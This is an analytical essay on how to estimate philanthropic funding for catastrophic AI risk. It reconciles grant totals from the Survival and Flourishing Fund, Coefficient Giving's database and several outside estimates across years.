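The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a fairness track, with its own evaluators, alongside its main track. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* says it wants AI to promote fairness and freedom both because this is right in itself and because it is a "stepping-stone to mitigating future risks to humanity". An estimator who accepts the second reason for every grant would count all of the track's money, while one who rejects it might leave out the whole track.

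Leaving out the whole fairness track would be a mistake. Its largest recommendation in 2025 was $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and it recommended $170,000 for FAR AI, a technical safety group. Both organizations also received money from other evaluators in the round. Only three recipients relied entirely on the fairness track, and they received a total of $506,000. One of the three, a collaboration with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, probably belongs in the count. Another, a responsible AI lab at Cornell, has a less clear link to catastrophe.

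The decision made little difference in 2025, since removing all three would lower Garcia's AI figure by less than 2%. It mattered more in 2024, when the track recommended $2.26 million, including $1.45 million for seven recipients that no other track supported. That $1.45 million included $258,000 for JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, and equals 11% of McAleese's AI safety figure for the round.

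A workable rule is to include a dual-purpose grant in a narrow total if the funder or recipient describes a specific way the work could help prevent a catastrophe. A grant for an audit method that could detect both discrimination and deception by a model would qualify. A grant justified only by the general claim that fairer societies handle AI better could count only toward a wide total. A dual-purpose grant can appear in full in separate totals for fairness and catastrophic risk, but adding those totals together would count it twice.

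### Fractional attribution

Fractional attribution means counting only part of a grant. If *A* is the amount of a grant and *f* is the share attributed to catastrophic AI risk, the total is the sum of *f* × *A* over all grants. If 40% of the Foundation for American Innovation's work qualified, for example, its $777,000 would add $310,800. (The 40% is hypothetical.)

The share of a grant that counts as catastrophic AI risk work can be estimated from the recipient's budget, staff time or list of projects. Budgets are usually best, because counting projects gives a small report the same weight as a large programme. None of these shows exactly what an extra dollar pays for. A think tank might use general support to expand its AI team, or a restricted AI grant might let it spend its other money on something else.

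Garcia's classification of the 2025 round is a simple version of this. For each cause, his minimum counts only organisations that he was confident worked mainly or entirely on it. His maximum adds the full amount for every organisation with that cause as one of its two. He then takes the average:

| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28,167,000 | $30,623,950 | $29,395,475 |
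| Biosecurity | $2,254,000 | $2,879,000 | $2,566,500 |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $30,000 | $292,000 | $161,000 |
| Various | $1,324,000 | $2,893,950 | $2,108,975 |
| **Sum** | **$31,775,000** | **$36,688,900** | **$34,231,950** |

The minimums leave out organisations with two causes and the maximums count them twice, so the minimums add up to $2,456,950 less than the total and the maximums to $2,456,950 more. The gap between the minimum and maximum for AI is also $2,456,950, so every organisation with two causes had AI as one of them. Averaging the minimum and maximum for AI therefore amounts to setting *f* at 100% for organisations that clearly work on AI, 50% for those with AI as one of two causes, and 0% for the rest.

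The 50% is a guess, but it has little effect on the AI figure, which would be $28.8 million with 25% and $30.0 million with 75%. The averages add up to the total only because no organisation has more than two causes. If an organisation with three causes received a $300,000 grant, each cause would get an average of $150,000, and the grant would add $450,000 to the sum.

The 100% and 0% shares matter more. If a tenth of the money for organisations in the AI minimum paid for something outside catastrophic risk, the figure would fall by $2.8 million, which is more than the gap between minimum and maximum. This is quite possible, because Garcia's category was "AI", not "catastrophic AI risk". There are probably errors in the other direction too. The biosecurity minimum equals the total recommended for SecureBio and SecureDNA, but SecureBio also tests what AI models know about virology. The minimum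 for various causes matches the total of five recommendations that fit his descriptions, including $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he seems to have given community building no AI share.

Garcia would be very surprised if corrections moved any category by more than a few percent. His confidence seems justified for AI in general, but too strong for catastrophic AI risk. He also omitted Forethought Research, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. His total is $103,000 below the sum of the published recommendations, which is exactly the amount recommended for Forethought. Adding it would raise the AI average to about $29.5 million of $34.33 million, or 86%.

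That share shouldn't be applied to other years. McAleese's figures for 2024 give 66%. He and Garcia used different rules, but Garcia also thinks the fund has shifted towards AI. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added theme rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and planned to give $6–12 million in total across the three (*SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*).

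### Narrow and wide totals

A narrow scope has the advantage of tracking a small, distinct field whose members know one another, compete for the same grants and would notice if a major funder left. The total is useful to an organisation planning its budget or a donor asking whether the field has room for more money. It also requires fewer guesses about what fraction of a grant to include, and is easier to compare with the early counts. However, it can rise without any change in the work, for example if a biosecurity group starts describing itself as an AI safety group.

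Supporters of a wide scope can point out that useful research helps regardless of what its author calls it. If university researchers with no interest in catastrophe make models much easier to inspect, the problem is less neglected than it appears from a narrow total. But it is hard to decide where a wide scope should end. McAleese's estimate of academia's yearly contribution ranged from $220,000, counting only academics in the effective altruism movement, to $64 million, counting others as well. Much of that would be government money, which a philanthropic total excludes, but the same uncertainty affects private grants to universities.

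For a donor choosing between causes, a narrow total is the better starting point, because a wide one can easily depend more on guessed fractions than on grant records. But a narrow total alone makes the problem look more neglected than it is. An estimator should publish both, along with the rule for each. The following rule would work for most purposes:

| Type of work | Narrow total | Wide total also includes |
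|---|---|---|
| Policy think tanks | Organisations and programmes focused on catastrophic AI risk | A share of general support for think tanks with other programmes |
| Careers and community | Training for catastrophic AI risk work | A share of broader programmes |
| Forecasting | Forecasts about advanced AI | A share of general forecasting platforms |
| Information security | Theft of advanced models; very damaging attacks by AI | Other security research on AI systems |
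| Biological risk | What AI adds to the danger | General defences that AI makes more urgent |
| Welfare of AI systems | Nothing | Nothing; reported on a separate line |
| Academic research | Grants made because of catastrophic risk | A share of similar research funded for other reasons |
| Present harms | Grants with a specific link to catastrophe | Other grants that the funder says serve both aims |

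For the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, Garcia's minimum of $28.2 million reasonably approximates the narrow total, though it may include some work on present harms. Adding the $2.25 million for SecureBio and SecureDNA to his maximum of $30.6 million gives a wide total of about $32.9 million, which is 17% higher. The gap is probably larger for funders that support more university research.

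The estimator should also publish the list of grants with the share of each that was counted, so that someone who disagrees about Metaculus can change one number instead of starting again. To calculate growth rates, the estimator should compare totals that use the same rule.

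## Extracting totals from Coefficient Giving's grants database

Manifund's figures for 2025 add up to roughly $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplies $409 million. A 10% error in Coefficient Giving's figure would change the total more than leaving out Macroscopic Ventures, so that figure deserves the most careful count. The grant records are public and anyone can repeat the count, but existing counts disagree. For 2024, one count is more than $100 million below what Coefficient Giving says it committed.

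### What the records contain

Open Philanthropy published its grants in a single database. Coefficient Giving now has a separate database for each of its funds, covering the fund's whole history. Navigating Transformative AI is the main one for estimating spending on AI risk. Longterm Wiki's list of the funds also includes Forecasting and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, and both may contain grants for AI work.

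Each entry gives the recipient, project, amount committed and award date. Most grants made between 2012 and mid-2025 also have a page with a short summary, which often gives the grant's length. For example, the summaries alongside Open Philanthropy's *Virtue AI NeurIPS Prizes* include two grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of $600,000 over three years and one of $400,000 over two. Coefficient Giving stopped writing these pages in mid-2025, shortly before its largest AI grants, so the length of a recent grant may be available only in an announcement.

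Coefficient Giving's grant labels have changed along with its name. Longterm Wiki's *Lee Foster* reproduces the record of a $223,000 grant for a database of attempts to misuse language models. The record opens with the new fund name, Navigating Transformative AI, and closes with the old focus area, potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Someone who searches for only one name could miss grants or wrongly conclude that a programme had closed.

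Grant amounts can change after the award. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which trains engineers for alignment work, received £245,895 in July 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* gives this as $318,272 at the exchange rate of the time, and notes that the funder updated the amount in August. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* notes a change of amount in May 2025. Records downloaded a year apart can therefore give different totals for the same past year.

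The records are also incomplete. Coefficient Giving withholds a few grants and has not yet posted some recent ones, and the old database generally omitted money from donors other than Good Ventures. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy called the database an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work for this last reason, and considered closing it because it was almost identical to Good Ventures' own list. Coefficient Giving's current publishing policy doesn't mention this exclusion, so it is unclear whether it applies to the newer databases.

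### From records to a yearly total

The extraction takes six steps:

1. Save a dated copy of each relevant database, from Coefficient Giving's own pages if possible. Copies on other sites can lag behind. A commenter on *EA Grants Database*, a site that combines several funders' records, found no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although one fund's own page had later ones. Another commenter thought that the smallest grants on the site were errors in reading the data. The site's creator has since fixed both problems.
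2. Take everything in the AI fund, under both its new and old labels, and remove grants that fail the scope rule, such as research on AI consciousness.
3. Look for AI grants in the other funds. In older records, many of them come under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. A keyword search finds candidates, but somebody has to read them: the global health call mentioned earlier has a budget of $10–30 million, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).
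4. Remove duplicates by matching the recipient, amount, date and purpose together. Matching on the recipient alone would delete renewals, which are common: ARENA's 2024 grant followed one from November 2023. A single entry may also group several similar grants, so the number of entries is not the number of grants.
5. Record the length of each grant in its own column, even if the first total ignores it. Anyone who later wants to spread multi-year grants over the years of work will need it. It also helps to flag grants to other funders at this point.
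6. Add up the amounts by year of award, multiplying each by the share that the scope rule assigns to it.

The third step can change a total considerably. The examples here come from the records already mentioned and from other Open Philanthropy grant summaries:

| Grant | Amount | Label | Narrow total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue AI, prizes for a competition on the safety of language models and agents | $30,000 | AI | Include |
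| Lee Foster, database of misuse | $223,000 | AI | Probably include |
| ERA, fellowships on AI risk and a conference | $2,344,072 | Capacity building | Include |
| ARENA, training for alignment engineers | $318,272 | Capacity building | Include |
| Rutgers University, paper on how quickly AI might advance | $26,675 | Capacity building | Include |
| Michael Specter, courses on existential risk at MIT | $62,000 | Capacity building | Include a share |

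An estimator who filtered these six grants by the AI label would count $253,000. Adding the three capacity-building grants that clearly qualify raises the sum to $2,942,019, excluding any share of the MIT courses. The ratio between the two totals will be much smaller for the whole database, since these grants were chosen to illustrate the problem. But ERA's grant alone is larger than most grants in the AI category, where McAleese found a median of about $257,000.

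### The yearly series

Coefficient Giving's AI grants began in 2015. A few large grants are enough to set a minimum total for the early years. Counts for later years are more complete but differ in scope.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About $1 million | One gift, to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2017 | At least $30 million | One grant, to OpenAI's nonprofit |
| 2019 | At least $55 million | One grant, to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
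| 2021 | At least $11 million | One five-year grant, to the Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| 2022 | $62.1 million | Grants with the AI label, without policy or evaluations |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | Same |
| 2023 | About $46 million | McAleese's count of AI safety grants |
| 2024 | About $64 million | A secondary count of the database |
| 2025 | $324.3 million | The AI fund's public list |
| 2025 | $409.3 million | The same list plus Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities |

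The first two amounts come from Forbes India's *Change agents*. The 2022 figures and the first 2023 figure come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which takes the grants list as downloaded in October 2024, filters it by the AI label and separates policy from everything else.

Year-to-year growth rates calculated from this table mean little, because single grants change the yearly totals so much. McAleese counted about $336 million of AI safety grants since 2017. If that runs to the end of 2023, the average is $48 million a year, which is less than the Georgetown grant alone. The mean grant in his data was $1.67 million, more than six times the median. Leaving out a hundred small grants might barely change the total, but misdating one large grant could make spending appear to jump one year and fall the next.

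The 80,000 Hours estimate of about $40 million for 2019 can't be a plain sum of that year's AI commitments, because the Georgetown grant alone was $15 million larger. 80,000 Hours must have left the grant out, spread it over several years or treated it as something other than AI safety. The last option would be defensible, since Georgetown's centre works on policy for emerging technologies generally.

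Single large grants also affect the totals for recent years. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $36,566,000 to Redwood Research, a lab that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). That is 11% of the total on the AI fund's public list for the year. If the grant had been approved about six weeks later, it would have counted towards 2026. Listing the largest grant beside each year's total would show readers how much of a jump comes from it.

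### A fall that was partly a publication lag

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* estimated a year's grants before the year was over. From the $28 million of technical grants listed by then, it projected a full-year total of $10.8 million excluding evaluations and benchmarks, a drop of more than 80% from 2022. Including the 68% of funding that went to evaluations brings the projection to about $34 million.

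Open Philanthropy later said it had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and Berger's letter of March 2026 gives $46 million, so the projection was about a quarter too low. Its arithmetic only works if the list was complete to about the end of October, but Coefficient Giving usually takes a few months to publish a grant. If the list was complete only to the end of August, scaling up those eight months of grants would give $42 million for the year; if only to the end of July, the total would be $48 million. A lag of two or three months could therefore account for the whole error, but the author and the funder may also have defined technical safety differently.

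There was still a real fall. Open Philanthropy put about $25 million of its 2024 technical money into benchmarks for AI agents, which leaves about $21 million for everything else. That is roughly a third of the 2022 figure and twice the projection. (Some of the $21 million may have gone to other kinds of evaluation, which would make the fall steeper.)

The fall was due more to a shortage of people than of money. Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical safety grants in late 2024, agreed with a critic that a lack of grantmakers had held back the programme over the previous year or two. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Open Philanthropy said it had also been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants, and concluded that it had spent too slowly. The low total for 2024 is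 therefore poor evidence that its main donor had lost interest in AI risk.

### Coefficient Giving's own totals

In September 2026 the organisation published totals of its own. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives them for its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". Here they are beside the technical safety subtotals in Berger's letter and the counts from the database:

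| Year | Coefficient Giving's total | Technical safety alone | Database count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No figure | No figure | About $46 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million | About $64 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million | About $409 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | No figure | Incomplete |

McAleese's $46 million and Berger's $46 million measure different things. McAleese's is an outsider's count of the AI safety grants in the database for 2023, while Berger's is the amount that the technical safety team committed in 2024. Comparing the two might lead someone to conclude that funding was flat, and using Berger's figure for the whole AI portfolio would understate the 2024 total by more than $120 million.

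The database count is $104 million too low for 2024 and $58 million too high for 2025. No single explanation can account for both errors, so each possible explanation is worth testing separately.

Late entries should most affect a count made soon after the year ends. If the $64 million count missed the same share as the October projection did, the complete figure would be about $87 million, which would close $23 million of the 2024 gap. A new download should not have this problem for 2024, because the grants have had well over a year to appear.

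Other donors' money could explain a similar amount. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 across all causes. If their share was the same for AI, and the $168 million includes their money, the database would have omitted about $25 million. Both assumptions are shaky. Much of the outside money that year went to reducing lead exposure, which suggests a lower share for AI, and "Coefficient Giving committed" could refer to Good Ventures' money alone.

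Coefficient Giving's description of its total doesn't mention policy work, so the total may exclude it. That can't explain the 2024 gap, because adding policy work would make the portfolio larger and leave even more of it missing from the database count. It could help explain why the database count is higher than the total for 2025.

The total might include policy. The same announcement cites a large grant to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, as an example of the growth in the funder's work, and Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 mentions Epoch under AI governance and policy. If the announcement's wording is loose, $351 million could be close to the whole AI portfolio; otherwise it is a minimum.

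Different labels most likely explain the rest of the 2024 gap. Late entries and other donors together account for perhaps $48 million, and probably less, which leaves at least $56 million. Coefficient Giving's total explicitly includes fieldbuilding, but in 2024 Open Philanthropy recorded much of its AI fieldbuilding under capacity building, where a filter for the AI label would not find it. About 24 grants the size of ERA's would make up $56 million, which seems quite possible for a team that supports training programmes, courses, events and career advice. Downloading the 2024 capacity-building grants and classifying them would settle this.

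The 2025 count has the opposite problem, because Manifund's $409 million is higher than Coefficient Giving's $351 million. If Coefficient Giving had published every grant included in its figure, at least $58 million of Manifund's total would have to be for something else, such as policy grants or work on other catastrophic risks.

But the lists are probably incomplete. Manifund counted 226 grants in the AI fund and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities for 2025, while Berger says that the technical safety team alone made more than 200. That would leave fewer than 26 for policy and fieldbuilding, which is hard to believe of an organisation that runs open calls for both. Grouped entries may account for some of the difference and unpublished grants for the rest, though the latter is harder to test because nobody outside the organisation knows how many there are.

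For a yearly total, Coefficient Giving's own figures are a better starting point than a sum of the database. They include unpublished grants, and the same organisation calculated both years, presumably by the same method. However, outsiders can't apply a different scope rule to them. The database is better for calculating shares of the portfolio, such as the share that goes to policy or AI welfare. An estimator could calculate a share from the public grants and apply it to the funder's total, if the unpublished grants are similar enough. This is doubtful for policy, because political sensitivity is one of the reasons for withholding a grant.

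### Technical safety and the rest of the portfolio

Technical safety made up 27% of Coefficient Giving's total in 2024 and 45% in 2025. It more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million, while the rest of the portfolio grew by 59%, from $122 million to $194 million. Technical safety therefore accounts for about 60% of the increase in the total, and applying its growth rate to the whole portfolio would greatly overstate the portfolio's growth.

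The increase came largely from the 2025 request for proposals. Berger says the request helped to more than triple the year's technical giving, and that the team changed its approval process to move faster. If the year's $157 million technical subtotal includes Redwood's grant, that grant accounts for 23% of it, and the total without it would still be about $120 million. So unlike some earlier jumps in the series, this increase doesn't depend on one recipient.

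### What changed during 2026

In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, though he hoped it would. He reasoned that helping to start new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar at first than expanding existing ones. He preferred to build organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028, even if this meant slower growth in 2026.

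By May, Coefficient Giving's AI teams expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures during the year, plus money from other donors. In its September announcement, Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion, including $352 million in August, which is slightly more than it committed in all of 2025.

The organisation had found ways to commit more money with the staff it had. It shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. It also made bigger grants. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. (That category includes biosecurity, which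 had received more than $150 million by September.)

Coefficient Giving says it is acting urgently because its staff now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected, and because they want organisations to be ready for a possible wave of new donors. To prepare for those donors, some of the 2026 money is intended to increase what the field can spend later, so this year's commitments are an especially poor guide to this year's work.

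Four recent grants show how concentrated the money has become:

| Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving | $160 million | Not stated |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Two years |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years |
| Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Initial grant |

The grants total more than $308 million. Coefficient Giving doesn't say which of them it approved in August, but if Resolution's grant was among them, it made up 45% of that month's total. That grant is also larger than the technical safety team's total commitments in 2025. Multiplying August's total by twelve would give $4.2 billion a year, which nothing in the announcement supports.

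The expected $1 billion for AI is also hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's total planned giving. TNW reports that Berger expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it a one-off $1 billion for global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Adding more than $1 billion for AI and more than $150 million for biosecurity brings the total to over $2.15 billion, before counting farm animals or other causes. Most likely, the $2 billion is a rounded figure, or it counts money leaving in 2026 while the AI figure counts multi-year grants in full. An estimator should treat the $1 billion as a forecast of commitments and replace it once the grants appear in the database. Grants made in December will probably appear in spring 2027.

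## Reading the reports of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund

The published figures for what the Survival and Flourishing Fund and its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, gave in 2024 differ: $19.86 million in the fund's announcement of that year's grant round, $41 million on its homepage, and $51 million in Tallinn's own report. All three can be correct because they count different things. The gap between the first two alone equals 14% of McAleese's philanthropic total for 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants are small and easy to add up, but records of its recent grants are sparse.

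### How the S-process arrives at an amount

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly organises other people's giving. In each round a group of evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders, advises one or more donors through the S-process ("S" stands for "simulation"). The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains how the software turns opinions into dollars, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, gives a similar account after taking part in the fund's process four times. The steps are:

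1. Each evaluator gives every application a marginal utility function, which is a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do.
2. The donor sets similar curves for the evaluators, to express how far to defer to each of them.
3. The software lets the evaluators take turns. On each turn, an evaluator's money goes to the application with the highest remaining value on that evaluator's curves.
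4. The evaluators discuss the results, revise their curves and run the simulation again.
5. The donor makes final adjustments, and the fund publishes the amounts.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator with $200,000 values the first $100,000 for a research group at 1.0 per dollar and anything more at 0.4. For a think tank, she values the same amounts at 0.7 and 0.3. She gives $100,000 to each. But if another evaluator has already given the research group its first $100,000, she funds the think tank first and then gives the group a second $100,000, because 0.4 is more than 0.3. The group ends up with $200,000, half from each evaluator.

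The columns in the fund's results are therefore contributions to add together, not competing opinions about the right amount. In 2025 the AI Futures Project got $1,530,000 from evaluators in the Main Track, $361,000 from the Freedom Track and $144,000 from a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves, for a total recommendation of $2,035,000.

The tracks are a poor guide to what the money is for. Freedom Track evaluators recommended $13.99 million in 2025, compared with an advance estimate of $2–4 million, and $1,561,000 of their recommended total went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Only $1.11 million of the whole round went to applications that targeted freedom alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund breaks the round down by evaluators' track and by applications' track. Each breakdown covers the full $34.33 million, so an estimator should use only one to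 avoid counting the money twice.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's advance estimates are poor forecasts. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, none of its rounds from 2019 to 2024 came in below the estimate, and the 2025 round exceeded the top of its estimated range by 72%. For 2026, the fund budgeted a total of $14–28 million for its three main tracks, but the main round then recommended $63 million.

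### Speculation grants

A round takes six to eight months, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes speculation grants, which can arrive within weeks. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 people called Speculators have budgets for these grants, and the budgets totaled about $20 million by February 2025. A Speculator whose grants later do well in the S-process gets a larger budget.

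The fund sets a speculation grant against whatever the next round recommends. If *Y* is the speculation grant and *Z* is the recommendation, the recipient gets a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*) after the round. It therefore ends up with whichever of *Y* and *Z* is larger. Three cases from 2025 show how this works:

| Recipient | Speculation grant (*Y*) | Recommendation (*Z*) | Further payment | Total |
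|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | $170,000 | $371,000 | $201,000 | $371,000 |
| Open Memetics Institute | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $0 | $520,000 |

The speculation grants in the 2025 results total $7.67 million. Adding them to the $34.33 million of recommendations gives $42 million, which is $7.08 million too much. A speculation grant adds money only to the extent that it exceeds its recipient's recommendation, as with the Secure AI Project's $137,000. Seven recipients had an excess, totaling the $0.59 million that the fund reports.

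This check also suggests that the figures omit some speculation grants. The $7.67 million of speculation grants in the fund's summary of the round all went to organisations that also received a recommendation. But the fund says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, because getting one guarantees a place in the round. Applicants whom the evaluators then turned down presumably kept their grants, which appear in neither the recommendations nor the $0.59 million. The same is true of 2024, when another seven recipients account for the whole reported excess of $0.85 million.

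The missing amount is unknown but probably small. Many of the speculation grants in the results are for $10,000 to $40,000, so if 100 unsuccessful applicants had received grants of that size, the total would be too low by $1–4 million.

### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund also began recommending matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Each applicant chose a deadline and a matching rate between 0.25 and 4. At a rate of 0.25, Tallinn adds 25 cents to each outside dollar, up to the amount of the pledge. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the S-process, because the algorithm accounted for the outside money they would need to raise.

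The published list contains 29 pledges worth $8.83 million. Claiming all of them would take about $15.4 million in outside donations. The matching rate varies a lot between recipients. The Flourishing Future Foundation, at $3 per outside dollar, needed $90,000 to claim $270,000, while the Centre for the Governance of AI, at $0.25 per outside dollar, needed $2,784,000 to claim $696,000. Four organisations chose the $0.25 rate. Their pledges make up 26% of the pledged money but required 59% of the outside donations, so they were presumably among the harder ones to claim in full.

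The outside donations belong in the totals of whoever gave them. If another foundation's grant releases a pledge, both payments count. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, applicants can name donors whose gifts won't qualify for the match. This suits an organisation that already gets regular money from a large funder and wants the pledge to attract new donors.

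The deadlines affect which year the money belongs to:

| Deadline for outside donations | Pledges | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 4 | $1,879,000 |
| 31 March 2026 | 7 | $2,004,000 |
| 30 June 2026 | 7 | $2,402,000 |
| 30 September 2026 | 11 | $2,545,000 |
| **Total** | **29** | **$8,830,000** |

As much as $6.95 million of a "2025" round could therefore have been paid out in 2026, although recipients could claim it earlier. All the deadlines have now passed, so an estimator could ask the recipients how much they claimed. MIRI would be a sensible place to start, because the $1,392,000 pledged to it is the largest pledge on the list and 87% of its total recommendation.

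### What the 2025 round adds up to

The $34.33 million consists of five amounts. When the fund announced the results, $18.42 million was awaiting payment with no matching condition and $8.83 million depended on matching. Recipients already had $6.15 million from speculation grants. Another $0.05 million of speculation grants had been awarded but not paid, and $0.88 million more depended on matching. The $0.59 million in excess payments comes on top. These amounts produce four different totals:

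| What is counted | Calculation, in millions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Money already paid | 6.15 + 0.59 | $6.74 million |
| Money paid or due without matching | 6.74 + 0.05 + 18.42 | $25.21 million |
| Recommendations | 25.21 − 0.59 + 8.83 + 0.88 | $34.33 million |
| Money the fund expected to distribute | 34.33 + 0.59 | $34.92 million |

The best starting point for counting commitments is $34.92 million, minus any pledges that recipients failed to claim. The total reaches that amount only if every pledge succeeds and Tallinn, who has the final say over payment, completes every grant. The $25.21 million figure is more cautious, but it also includes grants that might not be completed.

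None of the four figures is a total of payments made in 2025. The $6.74 million covers only the period up to the announcement, and some of it may date from 2024, because the fund accepts applications for speculation grants all year. Only payment dates would show how much of the rest was paid before January.

All four totals also include work on other causes. Garcia's *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29 million of the recommendations as AI funding.

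The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists amounts that the fund thinks other donors should add to what Tallinn is funding. An estimator should leave these amounts out, since any donor who follows the advice will have a record of the gift.

### Why 2024 has two totals

The fund's homepage gives a total for each year. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* has a copy from February 2026, which lists $41 million for 2024, more than twice the $19.86 million in that year's main announcement.

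Part of the difference comes from a second round that the fund ran in 2024 for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a proposed technology that would build safeguards into AI chips. The fund expected to distribute $4.1 million in this round, which brings the total for the two rounds to $23.96 million. Tallinn did not provide all of this money. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Standards Infrastructure Project* records a $564,000 grant from the flexHEG round, to which a second donor, Blake Borgeson, contributed $17,000.

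The fund also started making grants outside its rounds. Its Initiative Committee consists of Tallinn, two advisers and a few anonymous voters, and it approaches organisations itself instead of taking applications, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*. The round announcements don't include its grants, but Longterm Wiki lists four, worth $6 million in total: $4 million from 2024 (*General support of Safe AI for Humanity*), $1 million (*Grant to Center for AI Safety*), $600,000 (*Grant to Epoch AI*) and $400,000 (*Grant to Institute for Security and Technology*). The site marks the two smaller entries as verified and the two larger ones as needing attention, so $5 million of the total needs checking against the fund's own list.

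| Part of the 2024 total | Amount |
|---|---|
| Main round | $19.86 million |
| FlexHEGs round | $4.1 million |
| Four Initiative Committee grants | $6.0 million |
| Unexplained | About $11 million |
| **Homepage total** | **$41 million** |

More Initiative Committee grants are the most obvious explanation for the remaining $11 million, but another possibility also fits the numbers well. In 2023 the discrepancy is reversed, with $42.29 million in the fund's two announcements and only $33 million on its homepage. The second announcement included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with Tallinn as its largest funder. Without that money, the 2023 total is $32.67 million, which matches the homepage figure when rounded.

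The homepage may omit the Lightspeed money, or the fund may have assigned it to 2024, which would leave only about $1.4 million of that year's total unexplained. The long-run totals also fit, since all the announcements from 2019 to 2025 and the four committee grants add up to exactly the homepage's cumulative total of $152 million. This match could easily be a coincidence, because the committee may well have made more than four grants, and the homepage differs from the announcements by about $2 million in 2022 for no apparent reason.

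Readers can check this by downloading the fund's grants list, which labels each entry with its round, and adding up the entries marked "Initiative Committee 2024". If they total about $17 million, they account for the whole gap.

Tallinn's annual report is a useful check on the $41 million. It counts $51 million of "endpoint grants" in 2024, plus $2.0 million for administration and software development. Tallinn was reporting against a pledge tied to the price of a cryptocurrency, so he had a reason to count everything he gave. If the fund had organised only the $24 million from the two rounds, he would have had to give at least $27 million through other channels. That is possible, but the homepage's $41 million would leave about $10 million for other channels, which is more believable.

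The fund's $41 million and the donor's $51 million are mostly the same money, so a table of funders should have a row for only one of them. The fund's figure is easier to use because its grants are public and an estimator can classify them. The donor's remaining $10 million or so would need a separate row, with a guess about how much of it went to AI.

McAleese's figure of $13.2 million for AI covers only the main round. Adding the flexHEGs round and the committee's grants to Safe AI for Humanity, the Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI gives about $23 million, which is a reasonable minimum. Counting all of the remaining homepage total as AI would give about $34 million, which is close to a maximum unless McAleese classified the main round too strictly.

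### The fund's yearly series

The table compares each year's total from the round announcements with the figure on the homepage. Announcements from the second half of 2023 onwards give the amounts the fund expected to distribute, while those for earlier rounds give the amounts it distributed.

| Year | Round announcements | Homepage | Main reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.01 million | $2 million | Rounding |
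| 2020 | $5.45 million | $5 million | Rounding |
| 2021 | $19.37 million | $20 million | Unknown |
| 2022 | $18.06 million | $16 million | Unknown |
| 2023 | $42.29 million | $33 million | Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $23.96 million | $41 million | Initiative Committee, and possibly Lightspeed |
| 2025 | $34.92 million | $35 million | Rounding |
| 2026 | $63 million recommended in the main round | No figure yet | Theme rounds still to come |

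The fund's giving fell by 15% in 2025 according to the homepage column and rose by 46% according to the announcements column, but both comparisons have problems. The homepage figure for 2025 matches that year's round almost exactly, so it includes little or nothing from the Initiative Committee. The committee may have made few grants in 2025, or its grants may not have been listed by February 2026. The announcements exclude the committee in both years, so they are a fair guide to the growth of the rounds but not of the fund as a whole.

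McAleese's estimate of about $30 million for AI in 2023 includes Lightspeed Grants. They belong in a total of all AI safety philanthropy, because Tallinn and others did give the money. But his 2024 figure covers only the main round, so comparing the two years would show a fall of more than half, much of it due to what the 2024 figure leaves out.

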